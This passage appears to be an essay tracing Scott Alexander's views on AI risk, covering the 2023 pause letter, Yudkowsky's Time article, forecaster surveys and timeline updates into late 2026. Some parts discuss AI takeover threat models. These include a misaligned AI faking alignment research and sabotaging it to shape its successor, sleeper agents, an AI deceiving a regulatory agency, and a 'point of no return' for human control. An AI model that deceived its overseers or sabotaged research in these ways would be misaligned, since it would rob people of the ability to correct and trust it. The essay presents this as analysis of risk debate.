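He also considered the simpler explanation that OpenAI was a normal company that wanted to make money and said nice things to avoid criticism. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had recently collapsed in a fraud, and Alexander wished he had been warier of likeable founders who praised his blog and claimed to be saving the world. Even so, he wanted to thank OpenAI and hold it to its promises. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, for example one with better than even odds of success within two years. Alexander asked who would judge the odds, and set himself a reminder to check a year later whether anything had come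 of it.

### Betting the world at good odds

Alexander generally thought that people regulated new technology too much, so he had to explain why AI was different. Aaronson had compared AI's opponents to anti-nuclear campaigners, who were certain they were saving the world but made nuclear plants slow and expensive to build, which left everyone burning more fossil fuel. In *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, published on Astral Codex Ten in March 2023, Alexander agreed about nuclear power and complained similarly about housing restrictions. He called technology "a great bet", but he thought that a gambler should never stake everything on one bet, however good, and that building something that could destroy the world was staking everything.

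The Kelly criterion is a rule for how much to stake on a bet. For example, a gambler with $1,000 might be able to bet repeatedly at even odds with a 60% chance of winning. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of the money each time, the money grows at an average rate of 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f) per bet. This rate is highest when f is 0.2, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. After ten bets of 20%, the gambler has $1,480 on average, and about $1,220 after a typical run of six wins and four losses. Staking everything each time gives a much higher average, about $6,190, but leaves the gambler broke 99.4% of the time. The whole average comes from the 0.6% chance of winning all ten bets and ending up with just over a million dollars.

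Several readers complained that Alexander had asked them to assume that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, which makes staking everything correct. The Kelly rule maximises expected utility only for people whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. One reader explained that someone who follows the rule will almost certainly end up richer than someone who follows a different strategy, if both go on for long enough. That doesn't help much with AI, since nobody can play again after extinction, but Alexander didn't really need the rule, only the premise that people have to survive to enjoy any later inventions.

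Taken strictly, the rule also forbids too much. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no odds short of certainty would justify staking everything. A reader asked whether physicists should have stopped using the Large Hadron Collider in case it destroyed the universe, and by this rule they should have. So Alexander still needed to show that the risk from AI was big enough to worry about. On that question, a commenter made the awkward point that opponents of nuclear power had probably been about as worried about it as he was about AI.

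Another reader thought the Kelly rule supported AI research, because people can make small bets on many different projects, such as ChatGPT and the chess program Stockfish, and raise the bets that turn out well. That works only if people can survive the losing bets, which is the point in dispute. Somebody else argued that refusing to build AI was the real 100% bet, because it makes sense only if the critics are certain to be right. This is a fair objection to a permanent ban but not to a delay, since people who wait can still build AI later. The hardest problem for Alexander was that a country that gives up AI can't stop others from building it, so it can't leave the bet the way a gambler can leave a casino.

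### The pause letter and the Time article

OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, a line Alexander had quoted. The Future of Life Institute also used the line in its letter and responded, "We agree. That point is now," as quoted in The Motte's *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 27, 2023* (2023).

The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if companies didn't agree quickly. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent experts would check compliance. Other AI research could continue. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking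 of large amounts of computing power, and legal liability for harm from AI.

More than 1,100 people had signed the *FLI open letter* by the night of 28 March, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). They included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and, more surprisingly, Gary Marcus. The member of The Motte who posted the letter thought Sam Altman had signed too, then couldn't find his name and blamed the mistake on lack of sleep. Altman's name may really have been there, because someone on LessWrong, which hosted a copy of the letter, complained that it was too easy to sign with a false name.

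Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter calling for a six-month pause. In TIME's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he wrote that a pause that long would be better than nothing but that the letter was "asking for too little". Scientists and engineers usually learn from their failures, but he thought a failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody to try again. If AGI research had to meet the standards for an ordinary road bridge, he wrote, "the entire field would be shut down tomorrow".

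In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He might have allowed an exception for AIs that only solved problems in biology, but would have dropped it if it complicated matters. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power allowed for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and should fear a war less than a violation of the moratorium. He wanted governments to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary.

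Yudkowsky was proposing a policy for governments, not asking readers to attack anything. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* noted that he hadn't called for any specific strike. In The Motte's *Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023*, someone insisted that Russia and China were supposed to join the agreement and that this was "explicitly not nuclear war". That is true if the plan works, but the airstrikes were for countries that stayed out, and under the plan some of those could have nuclear weapons.

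### Reactions on the blog and The Motte

In Open Thread 269, one Astral Codex Ten reader thought the letter was meant to appeal both to people who feared extinction and to people who feared disruption in the near future. The reader also noticed that it didn't define "more powerful than GPT-4", which matters if governments are going to enforce a pause. Another commenter repeated Altman's argument that reaching AGI soon and gradually would be safer than reaching it later and suddenly, because computers would keep getting cheaper during any pause. A prediction market put the chance that at least one major lab would commit to a moratorium at 33%. A reader found this plausible, since plenty of labs were six months behind anyway.

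The following thread on Astral Codex Ten was less about practical details. One commenter asked whether the people warning about AI would look dumb if nothing had happened in ten years. The best answer was that someone who plays Russian roulette will probably survive, but is still stupid to play. When a reader brought up doomsday cults, another replied that cults usually promise a grand meaning or rescue by spaceship, while people who feared AI expected a sad end without even time to brag about being right.

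Readers also argued about using force to stop AI. One compared it to fighting the American Civil War to end slavery, and added that the global south would survive a nuclear war, though they didn't expect one. Someone objected that slavery doesn't help a country defend itself but AI probably does, so threatening war might start an arms race. Yudkowsky's plan has the same problem, because a government that believed AI would kill everyone wouldn't need the threat, and one that didn't might want AI more. Elsewhere on Astral Codex Ten, a parent supported a pause in the hope of reaching retirement and seeing their children grow up.

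No r/slatestarcodex thread about the letter or the Time article has been found, so its members' reactions are unknown. Discussion on The Motte is a poor guide to them, because people went there specifically to argue about politics.

On The Motte, many people were more afraid of the state than of AI. The person who posted the letter wanted as many competing superhuman AIs as possible and feared that a delay would let governments take control of them. They thought China was too far behind to matter much, but another member expected China to overtake America during a pause, while Western companies carried on in secret. A third compared supporters of AI safety to church officials designing printing presses that couldn't print heresy, and preferred a tiny chance of extinction to "some horrible despotism". That preference is reasonable if the chance really is tiny, but another member pointed out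 that Yudkowsky thought death was the default outcome. Somebody who didn't think alignment was an insurmountable problem supported "slowing the hell down".

The Time article also made some people worry about credibility. In *Culture War Roundup for the week of March 27, 2023*, a former donor to Yudkowsky's institute was willing to listen to the letter's signatories but feared that Yudkowsky would make ordinary people ignore the whole subject. In May, a member who mostly agreed with Yudkowsky called his EconTalk podcast interview "a train wreck". When the host asked why AI would kill everyone, Yudkowsky asked him to explain why it wouldn't. The member wanted a five-minute explanation that a member of Congress could follow. Someone else wondered, half jokingly, whether a hostile AI would promote a terrible spokesman to discredit its opponents.

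### Aaronson's four questions

In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Aaronson asked the signatories four questions. He was spending the year at OpenAI working on AI safety but said he spoke only for himself. He disagreed with Yudkowsky but thought Yudkowsky's side could answer all four.

| Question | The answer Aaronson thought Yudkowsky's side could give |
|---|---|
| Would the same reasoning have stopped the printing press or the internet? | No, because AI could become to us as we are to orangutans |
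| Why six months, and not six weeks or six years? | Six months is far too short, but better than no pause |
| How would anyone know it was safe to continue? | We would understand AIs well enough to explain mathematically why they won't do anything bad |
| Were you mocking GPT until last week, and if so, how can it now be an existential danger? | GPT-4 is extremely impressive, which is why it's terrifying |

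Aaronson was mainly criticizing people who signed the letter while still ridiculing both GPT and predictions of an apocalypse. An academic friend had told him that GPT-4 had made everyone's papers on ChatGPT obsolete, and he concluded that six months was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences.

The joke is a little unfair, because a commenter named Alexis Hunt gave a case for an eighteen-month pause that didn't depend on extinction. Hunt thought this was long enough for governments to write rules for known problems such as copyright, and short enough to push them to act. The fourth question also omits the possibility that an AI could be clever enough to do damage but too unreliable to trust, and that a cleverer one may be no more reliable.

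Aaronson said that one major human tragedy caused by generative AI might be enough to make him support a slowdown. But he saw too many gaps in the story that began with training GPT-5 and ended with the death of his children. He also couldn't see why that story was a thousand or a million times likelier than one in which GPT-5 saved the world. A commenter answered only the second objection, arguing that even 50/50 odds would justify Yudkowsky's plan.

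### The autumn debate

Alexander doesn't seem to have taken a public position on the letter that spring. In October, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, he reviewed a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Everyone in the debate agreed that AI was dangerous, and many had signed the letter, but the organisers couldn't find anyone to argue for its proposal. Alexander called the letter "such a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported it". He thought people had signed it to show support for one of the positions it compromised between. He sorted the proposals in the debate into five kinds.

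| Proposal | What would happen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Companies stop training bigger models for six months or so | Progress resumes with a jump, and less careful developers catch up |
| Surgical pause | Leading companies stop just before AI becomes dangerous | Nobody may know when that is, or how big their lead is |
| Regulatory pause | Companies stop until governments have an agency to check new models | An AI might deceive the agency, or be dangerous even during testing |
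| Total stop | Governments ban advanced AI for as long as they can | Eventually people will be able to train it on a laptop |
| No pause | Companies continue at the current rate | Alignment research may not keep up |

During a simple pause, chips keep improving while companies wait. This creates a "compute overhang", so the first model after the pause can be much stronger than the last one before it. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, expected the least careful researchers to join labs in countries that hadn't paused, perhaps by working remotely. Participants also drew different lessons from nuclear weapons. Gerald Monroe noted that many countries had built them, while David Manheim thought treaties had limited how many did.

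Under a surgical pause, if the West is two years ahead of China, it should stop for just under two years. This is close to the race argument that Alexander had doubted in the spring, though it doesn't require anyone to speed up first. It has the same weakness, since a lead of a few months allows a pause of only a few months.

Alexander usually complained about overcautious regulators, but he thought that overcaution could be useful for a regulatory pause on AI. He wrote that the United States had had no major nuclear accident since it created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, though mainly because the commission had stopped people from building plants. (A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, so this depends on what counts as major.) He argued that a regulator that prevents nearly everything is terrible for housing or medicine, but might be acceptable for something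 that could destroy the world.

He was willing to consider a regulatory or surgical pause. He wanted a strong one if other countries joined, and otherwise one weak enough that America wouldn't fall behind hostile countries. He didn't want AI development to stop forever. By then he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, lower than in March. But he thought that without AI there was a better than even chance of extinction or severe decline within a century, most likely through engineered diseases. He gave little support for this second estimate, though it made him much less willing to accept a long delay.

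Matthew Barnett, another participant, thought that an indefinite pause would need something like a global police state. Alexander replied that California had effectively banned building houses without becoming a police state. Barnett answered that a ban on AI can't have exceptions, because it fails if somebody can train an AI in Switzerland. Holly Elmore, who was organising protests against AI companies, complained that Alexander hadn't considered what to do if nobody ever solves alignment.

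Alexander answered the objection that China would never agree by saying that America could start negotiating and sign a treaty only if enough other countries did. He was still making this point in 2026, when he complained in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* that most debates hadn't got past the false claim that a pause has to be unilateral.

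## Did estimates of timelines and risk change?

Anyone deciding whether to support a pause needs two estimates: how soon powerful AI will arrive, and how likely it is to kill everyone when it does. People in the 2023 debate often conflated them. They are connected, because an earlier arrival leaves less time for alignment research, but one can change without the other. Someone impressed by GPT-4 might expect AGI ten years sooner than before and also, because GPT-4 was polite in conversation, expect AGI to be easier to control.

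### Forecasters and AI researchers

The clearest change was in timelines. Between 2022 and early 2023, the Metaculus forecast for superintelligence moved from about 2043 to 2031. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he suspected this shift was an overreaction.

Katja Grace's surveys of AI researchers found a smaller shift in the same direction. Respondents in 2022 gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060, and respondents in 2023 moved that date up to 2047.

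Their estimates of the danger hardly changed. Alexander had listed the median from the 2022 survey as 5–10%. The 2023 survey, of 2,778 researchers, produced headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have been biased towards alarmism. That is a good reason to distrust the 5%, but a bias present in both years wouldn't explain why the researchers changed their timelines but not their risk estimates. The researchers also disagreed widely about the risk. In 2022, 48% of those who answered gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

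### What readers thought

Alexander had tried to measure his readers' views on AI risk in 2016. He asked roughly three thousand people to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI was dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Everyone then rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10, and about half had also given a rating beforehand.

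Average concern rose by half a point, according to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. The four AI essays raised concern significantly more than the placebo did, but didn't differ significantly from each other. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained. People who had known little about the subject moved by 0.8 points, which wasn't clearly different from the change among everyone else.

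Alexander also asked about dates and dangers separately, using the same scale.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| How likely is it to become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| How likely is it to become superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| How likely is a superintelligent AI to turn hostile? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
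| How likely is a hostile superintelligence to defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The essays shifted readers slightly more towards thinking AI would be hostile than towards thinking it was close. All of these changes are small, and one commenter suspected that some of the effect was politeness towards an author who was obviously trying to persuade them, and wondered whether "someone less beloved" than Alexander would get the same result. Alexander replied that not all the placebo readers had spotted the placebo, since some kept asking what their essay had to do with AI. That doesn't really answer the objection, because the people who read the other four essays knew what he wanted them to think.

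Another reader found four people in the data who were as sure as the scale allowed that human-level AI would arrive, turn hostile and win, but rated their concern at 1 or 2. Perhaps they thought that clever people were already dealing with it, or that worrying was pointless. A concern score is not a probability, so these results are not comparable with later statements of p(doom).

Astral Codex Ten's 2022 reader survey form, *2022 ACX Survey Results*, asked for the "percent chance that AI will destroy humanity before 2100". The answers would be a useful baseline for measuring a change, but no summary of them has been found. Alexander's post on the survey, *ACX Survey Results 2022*, only links to a data file covering about 7,000 of the 7,341 participants. It also doesn't give the dates of the survey, so they may have answered before or after ChatGPT's release.

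It is also unclear whether Alexander asked the question again. Nearly six thousand people took each of the next two surveys, but neither *ACX Survey Results 2024* nor *ACX Survey Results 2025* mentions it. These results therefore don't show whether readers became more or less worried about AI after 2022.

Comment sections can be a misleading guide to what readers think, as Alexander found in 2025. Whenever he wrote about crime, the comments seemed to be full of people demanding harsher punishments. But in the survey, 86% of readers wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less even for someone caught ten times. He found a similar gap on homeless encampments, though he thought that might be partly because the survey offered a sensible option that may not be practical. People who argue about a subject online usually have strong feelings about it. For AI, it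 isn't obvious which way this would skew the comments, because both the people expecting extinction and the people who thought them ridiculous had plenty to say.

### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure opinion about the risk more carefully. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament for experts on particular dangers and for superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The participants gave estimates, tried to persuade each other, and then revised their estimates.

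According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert ended up estimating a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. The experts gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and the superforecasters gave 9%. For extinction caused by AI, the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, compared with Alexander's 33%.

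The institute published these results in July 2023, but the participants had stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out, so the tournament can't show whether ChatGPT changed anyone's mind. The results were awkward for Alexander, who had often praised forecasters of this kind. He responded in a post, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released as *The Extinction Tournament* on 25 July 2023. In lines that commenters on Astral Codex Ten quoted, he wrote that the study could have been "deliberately designed to make me sweat" and asked whether anyone was allowed to look at a poll of the best experts and forecasters and still disagree.

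His main excuse for disagreeing was that many of the participants hadn't met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other topics wasn't long enough to absorb them. He also complained that they made the "same dumb arguments" he had heard from everyone else. A sceptical reader felt the same way about the doomers' arguments, and said they weren't hard to understand. A ten-year-old can understand the story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips, so perhaps the forecasters had understood it and didn't believe it.

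Several participants described their experience in the comments, and their accounts give reasons to doubt the precision of the 0.38% figure, though they don't show that the right number is higher. One thought he had been counted as a superforecaster but said he wasn't really one. In his group, only about a third of the members joined the discussion, and one insisted that humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. A biology expert had gone along with what everyone else was predicting about AI. Another participant had the opposite complaint, that most of the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

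Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a good reason to discount superforecasters' timelines, but a weaker reason to discount their views on extinction, since someone who misjudges how soon AI will arrive can still be right about whether it will be dangerous.

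### Alexander's changing numbers

Alexander's estimate fell from 33% in March 2023 to about 20% that October. The tournament results came out between the two estimates and may have contributed to the drop, but he also wasn't very attached to the first one.

In April 2025 Alexander and several others published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a year. Its main author was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had written an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that a reader who missed the earlier piece's date could take it for a slightly garbled history of the last four years. Kokotajlo had since joined OpenAI, quit in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. Eli Lifland, the forecaster whose 35% was on Alexander's March 2023 list, was also on the team.

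Alexander expected all this to happen later than 2027, the year the title suggests. He gave his forecasts on 11 June 2026 in *My AI Opinions* (2026), after somebody had misinterpreted him. He defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median estimate for the time from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields was four years. His median for the time from AGI to a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, was ten years.

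Adding the medians together, which is only a rough method, puts superhuman AI in the late 2030s and the point of no return in the mid-2040s. In March 2023 Alexander had suggested imagining genius-level AI in the 2030s and world-killers in the 2040s, though he meant these dates as illustrations, not forecasts. Three years later his picture of the timing was still very similar, despite rapid progress and a famous scenario set in 2027.

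One commenter on Astral Codex Ten reasoned that if AGI arrived by 2027, employment in knowledge work should be collapsing by the end of that year, and offered to bet $3,000 against $1,000 that it wouldn't be. Others pointed out that Alexander had allowed for a delay between AI being able to do 90% of these jobs and AI actually doing half of them. He gave only a 25% chance that the delay would be less than three years. One reader multiplied the two figures and got a one-in-sixteen chance of AI replacing half of knowledge work by 2030. This is probably too low on Alexander's assumptions, because if AGI arrives early, it is also likely to spread quickly.

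People in the same thread described the present very differently. A tech lead said that senior engineers at their company no longer wrote code by hand and that the job had become almost unrecognisable in eighteen months. Someone at a state agency replied that nothing had changed there. One reader thought Anthropic's Fable model already met Alexander's definition of AGI, but another said it still got stuck in loops and wrote nonsense.

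On risk, Alexander's numbers are harder to compare, because he kept changing what they measured.

| Date | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | About 33% | Human extinction from AI |
| October 2023 | About 20% | AI destroying the world |
| June 2026 | 20% | The first AIs past the point of no return want to eliminate humanity |
| June 2026 | 30%, if that doesn't happen | Humanity permanently loses its potential in some other way |

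The last row includes AIs with slightly wrong values, a regime that uses AI to impose abhorrent values, and a nuclear war or engineered plague on the way to superintelligence. If every AI in the third row achieves its goals, the two figures for 2026 combine to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 44%. Alexander could therefore truthfully have given his p(doom) as either 20% or 44%. Compared with the 33% from 2023, the 20% would suggest that he had become less worried, and the 44% that he had become more worried. The fairest comparison is probably between the extinction figures, which fell in 2023 and then did not change.

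Alexander would have said 50% rather than 20% if companies did only the safety work that ordinary business incentives encouraged. Most of the difference came from his old hope that AIs would solve alignment before they became unstoppable, but he had some new reasons for it. Language models had turned out to be surprisingly friendly. Researchers had also found that training a model to misbehave in one way could make it worse in many others. Alexander took this as a sign that models learn good and evil each as a whole, so training one towards some good behaviour might make it behave well in other ways too.

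Alexander also had a better reply to the worry about sleeper agents. An AI with bad goals wants its successor to share those goals, and bad alignment research could leave the successor with different ones. The AI therefore has to do the research well, keep the real results for itself and give people convincing fakes, which gives people more chances to detect the deception. The argument is clever, but it still depends on somebody detecting it, and he admitted that AIs might learn to sabotage research before they were good enough to solve alignment.

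Alexander gave even odds that a "warning shot" would come before the point of no return. By this he meant an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as the September 11 attacks or the coronavirus in March 2020. The Hugging Face break-in a month later doesn't seem to meet that standard.

Alexander's lower estimate did not make him calmer in argument. In 2025 he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and in autumn 2026 he challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined and sent a courteous list of reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that he had proposed a debate only because California doesn't allow duels, and that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been "dishonorable".

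### The forecasts of November 2026

For a while, the scenario in "AI 2027" looked too fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the jump to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, without accounting for slower growth in computing power. By spring, they were already forecasting earlier dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

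Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November.

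All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow things down. They mean an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. In 2023, Alexander thought the Metaculus date of 2031 was an overreaction, but if they are right, it was too late.

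Adjusting their existing model to fit METR's figure gives a median of February 2027, while extending the trend in how much more work staff say they get done with AI gives mid-2028. METR was also very unsure of its estimate and wouldn't have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues admitted they had published in a hurry and might have made errors, but doubted these would change the main conclusions.

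The update changes the dates but gives no new probability of extinction. But it argues that companies are not on track to align such a system, so an earlier date means more danger, and it calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz thought the new forecasts went a little too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and complained that people who needed METR to tell them about the acceleration should have been paying attention months earlier. He also reported that Paul Christiano, whose estimate on Alexander's 2023 list was 10–20%, now thought AIs could take over within six to twelve months and was calling for a pause.
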